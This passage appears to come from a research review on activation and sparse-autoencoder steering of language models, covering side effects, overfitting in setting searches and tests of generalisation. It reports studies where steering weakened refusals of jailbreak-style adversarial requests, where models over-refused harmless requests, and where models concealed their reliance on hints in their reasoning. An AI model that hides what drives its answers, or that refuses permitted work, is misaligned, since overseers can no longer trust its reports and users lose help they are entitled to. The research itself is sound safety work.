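AxBench measures only two kinds of side effect, loss of relevance and loss of fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same Gemma models using 11 measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, needless refusals and resistance to harmful requests. Every activation steering method that introduced the concept more strongly than prompting did also caused more damage on average. A-PSR, for example, lowered scores on the 11 measures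 by an average of 11% of their range on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one.

That average gives each measure equal weight, so it can hide a serious failure. If steering destroyed a model's mathematical ability and left the other ten measures unchanged, the average damage would be only 9%.

### Inserting a concept is not correcting an error

AxBench rewards a model for bringing up an unrelated concept even where the result makes no sense, as Goyal and Daumé point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the benchmark samples its instructions at random instead of designing them to test each concept.

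In the first section's terms, nearly every answer is "wrong" before steering, because an unsteered model almost never mentions the Golden Gate Bridge unprompted. The error rate e is therefore close to 1, and there are hardly any right answers to damage. Correcting a recurring mistake means changing the minority of answers that are wrong and leaving the rest alone, so a method could rank first at inserting concepts and still fail at correction.

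*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) comes closer to correction by comparing a single SAE feature with a difference-in-means vector on tasks that a program can check. To find the feature, Xie lists the features most active at the end of a prompt containing an instruction, such as a request for JSON (a structured data format), and removes those that are also highly active when the instruction is missing. Steering then has to produce the requested behaviour without the instruction.

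Steering with the averaged vector produced valid JSON 97.6% of the time, compared with 67.1% for adding the word "JSON" to the prompt and 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% for three SAE features with JSON-related labels. For answers entirely in lower case, the averaged vector succeeded 95.6% of the time and the two candidate features 91.1% and 92.2%. The labels of those two features had no obvious connection with lower case, so someone choosing features by label would have missed them.

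On arithmetic word problems, Xie reports that the SAE feature beat the averaged vector. The feature prompted the models to work step by step, but at a constant strength it often made them repeat a single word. Xie therefore made the push fade as the model wrote:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here t counts the generated tokens, and ω and k control how quickly the strength falls. The strength started at 400 to 600 and fell to about 1 within nine tokens, so steering mainly affected how the answer began. This may explain why it improved arithmetic, while *CorrSteer*, which steered at full strength throughout, made arithmetic worse. However, Xie tested models without instruction tuning and left out the instruction-tuned version because it already reasons step by step. The feature therefore added step-by-step reasoning that ordinary training also provides.

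Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, steer wrong judgements directly. The model reads a sentence such as "The welcome is warm" and labels it metaphoric or literal. One method adds a difference-in-means vector. The other changes only a small subspace:

h′ = h − αRRᵀh + αRRᵀμ

The columns of R span the subspace, and μ is the average activation for the label the researchers want. The formula replaces the part of h that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of μ. They train R by gradient descent so that swapping that part of the activation between metaphoric and literal sentences reverses the model's answer. They train one R on eight domains together, including taste, light and temperature, and a separate R for each domain.

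With the domains combined, swapping 16 dimensions reversed 79% of held-out judgements in Llama-3.1-8B and 81% in Gemma-2-9B. Each model's choice between the two labels thus depends heavily on a small part of the activation, which can be found without an SAE.

The design shows how many wrong judgements each method reverses, but not how many right ones it would damage. Li and colleagues steer only judgements they already know to be wrong, which is equivalent to having a perfect gate. Since there are only two possible labels, reversing any of these judgements corrects it. In use, nobody would know which judgements to reverse. Unsteered Llama-3.1-8B is right on 84% of these sentences, so even a method that corrected every error would lower accuracy if it damaged more than about 19% of the right answers.

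### What feature edits damage

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much feature steering harms a model's answers to questions unrelated to the steering goal. It tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a written request into feature edits. The tool generates examples with and without the requested behaviour, finds SAE features that tell them apart and optimises the values of those features.

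The researchers tested each of 14 behaviours, such as being funny, formal or persuasive, on 171 MMLU questions. They compared Auto Steer with a prompt that asked for the behaviour. A language model gave each response two scores out of 5, one for coherence and one for how well it showed the behaviour.

| Model and measure | Control | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, accuracy (%) | 64.1 | 66.2 | 46.3 | 52.9 |
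| Llama-8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama-70B, accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 86.9 | 73.4 | 79.0 |
| Llama-70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama-70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

Auto Steer changed the models' behaviour more than prompting did, but accuracy was 20 points lower than with prompting on the smaller model and 13 points lower on the larger one. The damage varied greatly between behaviours. On Llama-8B, steering towards a concise style left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards an educational one cut it to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Academic questions already call for concise answers, whereas humour and emotion push the model further from its normal response. Prompting for the same behaviours did not lower overall accuracy, so the loss probably comes from the steering rather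 than the style.

These edits changed the style of the answers. None of the features was chosen to make answers more accurate, so the experiment measures side effects and can't show what an edit aimed at a particular mistake would do. Auto Steer also changed behaviour more than prompting did, so the experiment doesn't compare their damage at equal effect, and a weaker edit might have done less harm. It didn't test an averaged or trained vector either, so it provides no evidence that global steering would have been safer.

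Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had already reported this kind of damage. It tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. For all 29, the model's general knowledge stayed roughly intact at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

Even within it, some features had effects well outside their labels. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion moved answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration moved them by 3.9%. The most encouraging result was a feature for considering multiple perspectives, which reduced bias in all nine categories tested without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. Anthropic did not compare the features with averaged vectors. In a small test, prompting had side effects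 similar to those of feature steering.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found broader damage in Phi-3 Mini. Amplifying features linked to refusal made the model refuse more safe requests and lowered its scores on factual and reasoning tests. The model never refused a question in those tests, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

A feature with a narrow label can therefore still have broad effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict from the SAE how far a feature's effects will spread, which could let developers reject some features before steering with them.

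### Safety losses that ordinary tests miss

Goyal and Daumé show that a steering method can pass the usual checks for side effects and still make a model less safe. They divide specificity, or how well an intervention preserves other behaviour, into three parts. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity covers behaviour close to the target, and robust specificity covers whether that nearby behaviour is still preserved when the inputs change.

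Their test case is a model that refuses harmless requests because they sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests while still refusing harmful ones. The researchers tested five global methods on four models, building each vector from 256 training examples. To preserve refusals of harmful requests, they included such refusals in the training data or designed the method to keep them.

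The table shows the results for difference-in-means vectors. The last column uses harmful requests with added text intended to get past the model's refusals.

| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | Safe on harmful requests (%) | Safe on adversarial requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
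| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Safety fell by 15 to 28 points on adversarial requests, but by at most eight points on ordinary harmful requests. A developer who checked only the first two columns would miss the larger drop and probably approve the intervention. All five methods, including the versions designed to preserve refusals, lowered the adversarial score on every model.

According to Goyal and Daumé, this happens because the adversarial text moves a harmful request close to harmless ones in activation space, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests also affects the disguised harmful one. A gate that reads the same activations could also misclassify the disguised request as harmless.

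General abilities mostly survived, except that a supervised steering vector cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. Global steering can therefore cause as much damage as Sprejer and colleagues found with Auto Steer. The two studies can't be ranked against each other because they used different models, goals and steering strengths, and Goyal and Daumé didn't test SAE features.

### Do narrow features cause less damage at equal effect?

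Stronger steering usually has a larger effect and does more damage, so comparing two methods at a single strength can be misleading. A fair comparison varies the strength of each method, then compares their damage at equal intended effect or their intended effect at equal damage.

Wu, Arora and colleagues did this for how strongly the output included the concept and how relevant it stayed to the instruction. In both models and at both layers tested, ReFT-r1 included the concept more strongly than SAE features did at any given level of relevance. It also beat difference-in-means vectors. So in the original AxBench experiments, the best trained vector did less damage than a single SAE feature for the same effect, although the SAE features had the poor labels described above.

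The newer comparison by Yang, Jiang and colleagues found results in the same direction. The table shows changes in AxBench's 0–2 ratings for Gemma-2-2B, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
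| Supervised steering vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

RePS and prompting have nearly the same effect, but RePS reduces relevance more than four times as much. ReFT-r1 and the supervised vector also have similar effects, but ReFT-r1 does less damage on both measures. The SAE methods are missing because they improved the overall score by less than 0.1, too little to compare usefully. More generally, directions taken from averages or SAE dictionaries had worse trade-offs than trained ones.

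*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) provides some evidence for sparse features. It uses gradient ascent to choose feature values and compares this with the same kind of optimisation on ordinary activations. The goal was to match answers to six levels of thinking used in education, from remembering facts to creating something new. Sparse features scored highest on five of the six levels by AxBench's measure. For "understand" they scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for ordinary activations and 0.752 for an averaged vector, but for "evaluate" they led ordinary activations by only 1.399 to 1.389. This suggests that AxBench's SAE features did badly partly because nobody optimised them. However, the margins are small, and these overall scores don't show how much damage each method does at equal effect.

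The closest example to correcting a specific failure is 2024 work by Karvonen and colleagues, cited in the AxBench paper. They used SAEs to stop models from writing regular expressions (compact text-search patterns) in code, and no other method they compared was better at both suppressing the patterns and preserving other abilities. A narrow feature should do well in cases like this because the unwanted output is distinctive and the model only has to avoid it.

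Narrowing the goal may also help without an SAE. One method Goyal and Daumé tested takes the over-refusal direction and removes its component along the direction for genuine refusals. In all four models, this reduced safety on adversarial requests by 3 to 6 points less than the difference-in-means vector did. Compared with that vector, it increased the number of harmless requests answered by a similar amount or more on the harder of two test sets, but usually by less on the easier one. In Liu's medical experiments, vectors for separate kinds of error also damaged fewer right answers than a shared vector.

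These results are better evidence for choosing a narrow goal than for choosing a narrow feature. When inserting concepts, trained vectors have so far done less damage than SAE features at equal effect, and prompting has done the least. For correcting recurring errors, no published comparison has tested SAE features and optimised vectors on the same failure while matching the number of answers they correct, so it remains unproven that targeted features cause less damage.

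## Does a correction hold beyond the benchmark it was tuned on?

A correction can fail outside its benchmark in several ways, and each needs a different test. Suppose a researcher builds a steering vector that stops a model from missing hazards in patients' messages. The vector might work only on the messages the researcher used to choose its strength, or only on messages in one style. It might also work by making the model flag every message as hazardous.

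| Test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| New items from the same benchmark | The settings fit chance patterns in the tuning items |
| Another dataset for the same task | The correction depends on one dataset's wording or format |
| Another task with the same fault | The correction covers one task and leaves the general fault in place |
| Another model | The result depends on a peculiarity of one model |
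| Nearby cases the model already gets right | The vector pushes every answer the same way |

A steering vector that made the model flag every message as hazardous would pass any test made up entirely of hazards, even hazards from another hospital, because only harmless messages would reveal the false alarms.

Two of the corrections described earlier were each tested on a second dataset. The chest X-ray features still improved the overall score, but Liu's vectors for medical reasoning errors failed on both sets of questions.

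### How tuning inflates a score

Steering has many adjustable settings, and choosing the best one on a single benchmark favours settings that score well by chance. Suppose steering has no real benefit, and each setting changes 40 answers out of 400, with each change equally likely to fix an answer or break it. If a researcher tries 100 independent settings, the best will gain about 4 points by chance, but its expected gain on new questions is zero. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because real settings are correlated, as neighbouring layers behave alike. Choosing SAE features involves searching through many more options.

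Researchers can't simply copy settings from earlier work instead of tuning their own. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that the best layer and strength usually differed between methods. They also differed between models. For one behaviour, the best layer for CAA was 7 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 25 in Qwen2.5-3B and 9 in Qwen2.5-7B. The best strength changed sign, from −1 in the smallest model to 3 and 2 in the larger two.

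A clean split therefore needs three separate sets of examples: one to build the vector or choose the features, one to choose the settings, and one for the final test. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used 40% of each dataset for building, 10% for tuning and 50% for testing. Versions of the same question also have to stay in the same set. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models away from flattering the user, kept both orderings of each question in the same half of the data. But it tuned on several splits, so 12–15% of its test questions had also appeared in tuning.

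Another safeguard is to tune less. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used steering vectors during training and applied them at a layer fixed in advance by rule, just past the middle of the network. It tuned the steering strength once, on a single model and task, and reused that value everywhere else.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses d′ to choose which layers to steer. d′ is the gap between the average positive and negative activations along the steering vector, divided by their typical spread, and computing it requires no steered output. In the most favourable case, steering only at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement, with 5 steered runs instead of 110. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and matched the best layer. The method was less reliable for vectors built from the last token alone.

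### A perfect score on contradictions

Testing on a clean split won't reveal that a vector just favours one answer if that answer is right for every item on which the researcher steers the model. Yuan and Vlachos showed this in August 2026 with a failure they call contradiction blindness. They gave models a premise and a conclusion, and asked whether the premise entails or contradicts the conclusion. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", but "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

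The main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, got 99.7% of 11,427 entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong. It answered "entailment" nearly every time, which still gave it an accuracy of 69.6% because most items were entailments.

To correct this, they built a difference-in-means vector from examples of the model's successes and failures, and added it at layer 13 of 16 with a strength of 1.5. A perfect gate applied the vector only on the kinds of rule that the model got wrong. Accuracy on those rules rose to 100% in all four models they steered, without hurting performance elsewhere.

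Then they removed the gate and steered the Llama model on 500 entailments of the kinds it already handled, a test they call cross-rule transfer. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, as mentioned earlier. The model now called 298 of the entailments contradictions, compared with 2 before steering.

This test works because both kinds of rule use the same two labels. General knowledge questions would probably have shown no damage, since "contradiction" is never one of the options. A vector built from the model's failures also damaged performance on MNLI, an older dataset of more natural sentences, cutting accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4%.

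Yuan and Vlachos also tried the vector, without a gate, on three other reasoning tasks with 100 problems each.

| Task | Right before steering | Right after steering | Corrected | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SpartQA (positions of blocks) | 71 | 29 | 29 | 71 |
| ProntoQA (chains of category facts) | 54 | 46 | 46 | 54 |

On CLUTRR, the model answered "entailment" to all 100 problems before steering and "contradiction" to all 100 after it. Judged by accuracy alone, steering would seem to have had no effect.

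### The logit bias and the token-position test

If the vector only favours a label, the simpler step of raising that label's score directly should have the same effect. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Yuan and Vlachos left the activations unchanged and added 3 to the logit for "contradiction", choosing 3 to match the vector's measured effect. With the perfect gate, this also scored 100%, and on the other three tasks it gave exactly the same accuracies as the vector.

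The matching accuracies are weak evidence on their own, because any intervention that made the model always answer "contradiction" would produce them. The token-position test is more informative, because the model writes a short justification before its label. Steering only at the label token corrected every contradiction, while steering only during the justification corrected none. The vector therefore changed the answer without improving the reasoning.

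The algebra explains why this is likely when the vector enters near the end of the network. A token's logit is the dot product of the final activation h with that token's output vector. Write w₁ for the output vector of "contradiction" and w₂ for that of "entailment". If v reaches the output unchanged, the gap between the two logits becomes

(h + αv)·(w₁ − w₂) = h·(w₁ − w₂) + αv·(w₁ − w₂)

The last term, αv·(w₁ − w₂), doesn't contain h, so it is the same for every question and acts as a constant bias towards one label.

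Suppose the model gives "entailment" a probability of 90% and "contradiction" 10%. The gap is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. A bias of 3 raises it to 0.80, and the probability of "contradiction" becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−0.80)) = 0.69

So a fairly confident "entailment" answer turns into a 69% "contradiction" answer. The same bias reverses any "entailment" answer with a probability below about 95%, whether right or wrong. This can raise accuracy if the model is less sure of its wrong "entailment" answers than of its right ones, but then a developer could get the same gain by requiring a higher probability before accepting "entailment".

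The derivation is approximate, because three more layers and a final rescaling step process the activation after layer 13. The real bias therefore varies somewhat between questions. The approximation is worse when the vector is added at an earlier layer. When Yuan and Vlachos steered at layer 2, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 78.9%, but 3,465 right answers became wrong. They report no results for this model's middle layers, where many other studies steer.

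### Weak points in the contradiction study

The main result comes from one model with 1 billion parameters. The study also ran the cross-rule test on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, but that model got only 45.2% of the supposedly easy rules right, below the study's 95% requirement. Steering raised its score to 74.2%. A Gemma model met the requirement with 98.9%, but the paper reports no cross-rule result for it.

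The most serious problem is that the table of steering strengths seems to conflict with the text. According to the text, no strength corrects the contradictions without destroying accuracy on entailments. But the table shows that steering without a gate scored 100% on the source benchmark at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and that accuracy collapsed only at 1.5. If those figures are right, a weaker vector fixed the failure without reducing accuracy on entailments, and the main conclusion is wrong. An appendix describes the figures as results on contradictions only, which would resolve the conflict, but the unsteered score in the same column, 69.6%, is for the whole dataset.

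The paper also gives two accounts of how the researchers built the vector. In one, all the examples were contradictions, and the successes came from prompts with worked examples. In the other, the successes were mostly entailments. The first account fits the results better, because building the vector that way would make it point from one label to the other. Measuring the angle between v and w₁ − w₂ would have tested Yuan and Vlachos's explanation directly, but they leave this to later work.

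Some of the labels are doubtful too. The dataset treats "A is next to C" as contradicting "A is next to B" and "B is next to C". The first statement doesn't follow from the other two, but it can be true alongside them. For example, Belgium borders France, France borders Germany, and Belgium also borders Germany.

The failure may also be less common than they suggest. Of the 18 models they tested, 12 identified under 1% of contradictions, but five of those 12 were failing at the task in general, since they also identified under 10% of entailments.

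One of the paper's explanations doesn't fit the data. Steering raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on CLUTRR from 0% to 100%. The paper attributes this to the vector making the model answer in the required format, with a label that happened to be right. But half the CLUTRR answers are "entailment" and half are "contradiction", so giving the same label every time would score 50%. Either the vector let the model express answers it could already work out, or something was wrong with the test.

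Despite these problems, the token-position test and the 298 false contradictions are strong evidence that the vector forced a label at a strength of 1.5. To find out whether it also does so at weaker strengths, someone would need to rerun those without a gate.

### Why the same vector helps some inputs and hurts others

A vector that works on average can push many individual answers the wrong way, even on new items from the same benchmark. Tan and colleagues showed this in 2024 with CAA vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality or its attitudes to AI risk. For each question, they measured how quickly the logit gap between the desired and undesired answers changed as they increased the steering strength. On several datasets, the gap shrank for almost half the questions.

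Part of the reason was a milder form of label preference. The datasets put the desired answer under "A" as often as "B", and under "Yes" as often as "No", but the vectors still worked better for one label than the other. The favoured label varied by dataset. Balancing the training examples is not enough to remove this problem, so researchers have to report results separately for each label.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* repeated the experiment on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7b-chat. Steering shifted the logits the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A small shift often leaves the answer unchanged, so these figures don't measure how often steering made an answer wrong. But they show that an average gain can hide many inputs on which steering is counterproductive.

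Two measurements on the training examples helped predict which vectors would be reliable. The first is directional agreement, which is how closely the difference within each pair of examples lines up with the average difference. The second is d′, which *Sweep Less, Steer More* uses to choose layers. When directional agreement and d′ were high, steering had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way.

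More data is unlikely to improve a bad vector, because repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples from the same dataset gave almost identical vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Braun concludes in the longer thesis that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is correlational and comes from one older model answering multiple-choice questions. But both measurements are easy to compute before steering, so researchers can use them to reject weak candidates early.

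Tan and colleagues also changed the system prompt or the user's instructions after building each vector. Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting tended to stay easy to steer (rank correlation 0.89 for a Llama model and 0.69 for a Qwen model), but the effect was usually weaker. Vectors tended to transfer better between settings in which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is inconvenient for error correction, because developers often want the model to do something it doesn't normally do.

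### What happens on new datasets

Results on new datasets are mixed. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) built a gate and steering vectors from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The same gate and vectors also improved scores on two other sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. But all three tests used multiple-choice questions about facts.

*Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) took vectors for falsehood from three fact-checking datasets and tested them on each other's data. Two of the datasets contain only standalone statements, and vectors from each lost 5–10% of their accuracy on the other. Vectors from the third, whose claims depend on accompanying evidence, lost up to 20%.

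Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran a stricter test in *SteerCheck*. They built vectors meant to keep a model factual when a user says something false, and fixed their settings and pass marks before looking at the results. On 1,024 new claims, the accuracy gain did not carry over in any of three models. In Qwen3-14B, the vector still shifted the logits towards the true answer, but this didn't reliably change which answer the model chose. In Gemma-3-27B, the vector shifted the logits slightly the wrong way.

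*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear positive result. Each question included a hint to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. Models often choose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning, and steering was used to correct this failure. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 6 on graduate-level science questions.

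A vector built on one dataset, or with one kind of hint, worked about as well as a vector built on the test dataset. Optimised vectors did about as well as averaged ones. One optimised vector was trained on a single sentence about considering the hints in the problem, and the sentence didn't name a particular hint.

But steering was reliable only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. It did almost nothing in Gemma-3 4B, and in Qwen-3.5 9B it helped on only one dataset. Nguyen and colleagues also used a probe's score on the test questions to choose the layer. This breaks the rule about clean splits, but it probably had little effect on the results because they didn't choose the layer by how well steering worked.

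### Correcting the user when the user is right

A vector that makes a model resist false claims may simply make it disagree more. Luo and colleagues tested for this with 64 facts, each in two versions. The user asserts something false in one version and the truth in the other.

Across two models and two scoring methods, steering moved the score towards the true answer in all four combinations when the user was wrong. When the user was right, it moved the score away from the true answer in three of the four, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed.

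The results differed when people rated the models' free-text answers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had failed the mirror test under both automatic scores, stated the correct fact 17 points more often when the user was wrong and 3 points more often when the user was right. Qwen3-14B gained only 2 points when the user was wrong and none when the user was right. These numbers are imprecise because they come from 64 facts, but they show that a correction can pass or fail depending on how researchers score it.

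Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem when they steered models to rely on a supplied passage over their own memory. The steered models made better use of passages with updated facts and still answered well without a passage, but irrelevant passages misled them more easily. The vectors had increased reliance on passages in general, including those the model should have ignored.

### What happens on new models

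Most steering papers test only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

DoLa is meant to make a model's answers more factual. It compares the model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen, so it adjusts the output instead of the activations. Its inventors had tested it only on the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA with ten models, and accuracy rose in two, stayed the same in five and fell in three.

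The other two methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, recorded while the model reads examples of a task. A task vector is an activation taken from a prompt that contains examples, and it replaces the activation at one layer. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The table shows how often each method recovered a given share of the accuracy the model reached with five worked examples.

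| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, searched settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are optimistic. For function vectors, the researchers tried 64 combinations of strength and number of heads at every layer, then reported the best score on the same 50 word pairs they had used for the search. Some of the improvement over the default settings must therefore be luck. This tuning also makes the failures more convincing, since nearly half the combinations of model and task still fell short of 90%.

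Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' designs, including their size, vocabulary and type of attention, but found no clear pattern. A developer therefore can't assume that a method will work on a new model just because it worked on a similar one.

A correction that also works on another model isn't necessarily real either. Yuan and Vlachos fitted a linear map from the Llama model's activations to the Qwen model's and used it to transfer their contradiction vector. Accuracy on the target items rose from 6.2% to 96.6%. But all models need some way to choose between two labels, so a label preference may transfer more easily than a better way of reasoning.

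### Factual consistency across languages

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) applied several of these tests to the same correction. A model's answer can depend on the language of the question. Some questions, such as the citizenship of someone who has held two passports, have more than one valid answer, and the model may favour one in English and another in German. Manev aimed to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

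Manev paired the answer the model preferred in English with the one it preferred in another language, and used CAA to turn the pairs into a vector. Three ways of forming the pairs and three languages gave nine vectors. For each vector, Manev searched 720 settings (48 layers at 15 strengths), then tested the chosen setting on separate items to see whether it still worked.

Corrections usually held beyond the benchmark they were tuned on. Distance between the two sets of answers was measured from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Steering reduced it for eight of the nine vectors, although only three of the reductions were statistically significant. One Bulgarian vector reduced the distance from 0.583 to 0.504, while a prompt asking the model to adopt the perspective of a typical Bulgarian reduced it to 0.490.

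Steering did much more harm than the prompt on ordinary facts that needed no correction. In one test, a Bulgarian vector worsened the answers about 182 subjects and improved them for 36, while a Spanish vector worsened them for 234 and improved them for 58. These counts compare the model's answers with its usual answers in the other language, so a worse score doesn't always mean a false answer, but overall the harm is still clear. The search over 720 settings didn't penalise this harm because it scored only the problem cases.

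The last test used 150 questions about everyday customs, such as what time people eat dinner. If steering had given the model a broader Spanish or German perspective, the model should have chosen the local custom more often. The steered model chose it on 33.3% of the questions, compared with 32.7% without steering, a difference of one question. With the prompt, the model chose it on 86.0%.

This comparison favours prompting, since the prompt asks for the view of someone from that country. The customs test is also very different from the factual questions used to make the vectors. Fine-tuning on the same pairs left the result at 32.7%, so the problem may lie more in the narrow training examples than in steering itself. Still, a vector that had passed a clean test on new items failed on nearby facts and on a broader task.

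### A test protocol

These studies suggest the following procedure for anyone who wants to show that steering corrects an error.

1. **Write down the goal first.** Define the failure, the smallest useful correction rate and the largest acceptable damage rate before steering anything.
2. **Split the data three ways.** Use one part to build the vector or choose the features, another to choose the settings and a third for the final test. Keep rewordings of the same question in the same part.
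3. **Include simple rivals.** Give a prompt, a plain averaged vector and, where the answers are fixed labels, a constant logit bias the same amount of tuning. Add random directions with strengths that disturb unrelated text equally. When Luo and colleagues did this, random directions produced on average 26.5% of the real vector's effect.
4. **Fix every setting, then run the test set once.** Report corrections and damage as counts, both with and without the gate. Show how often the model gives each possible answer before and after steering.
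5. **Steer cases the model already gets right.** They should have the same possible answers as the failures, as in the cross-rule test, and should include mirror versions where the usual correction would be wrong.
6. **Steer different parts of the response.** If steering the final answer token does everything and steering the reasoning does nothing, describe the result as a change of answer, not a repair of reasoning.
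7. **Move to a second dataset and a second task without retuning.** Choose a task with the same fault but different wording and a different mix of right answers.
8. **Repeat the whole procedure on another family of models.** Retuning is fair at this stage, as long as the new model gets its own clean split.

The number of cases in step 5 matters because even if steering damages none of 300 right answers, the true damage rate could still be as high as 1%. A 1% damage rate was enough to wipe out the gain in the first section's example of a model that is wrong 5% of the time. Many of the studies in this section used 50 to 150 cases for at least one of their tests. That is enough to detect a collapse like the fall from 99.6% to 40.4%, but far too few cases to show that a correction is safe to leave on.
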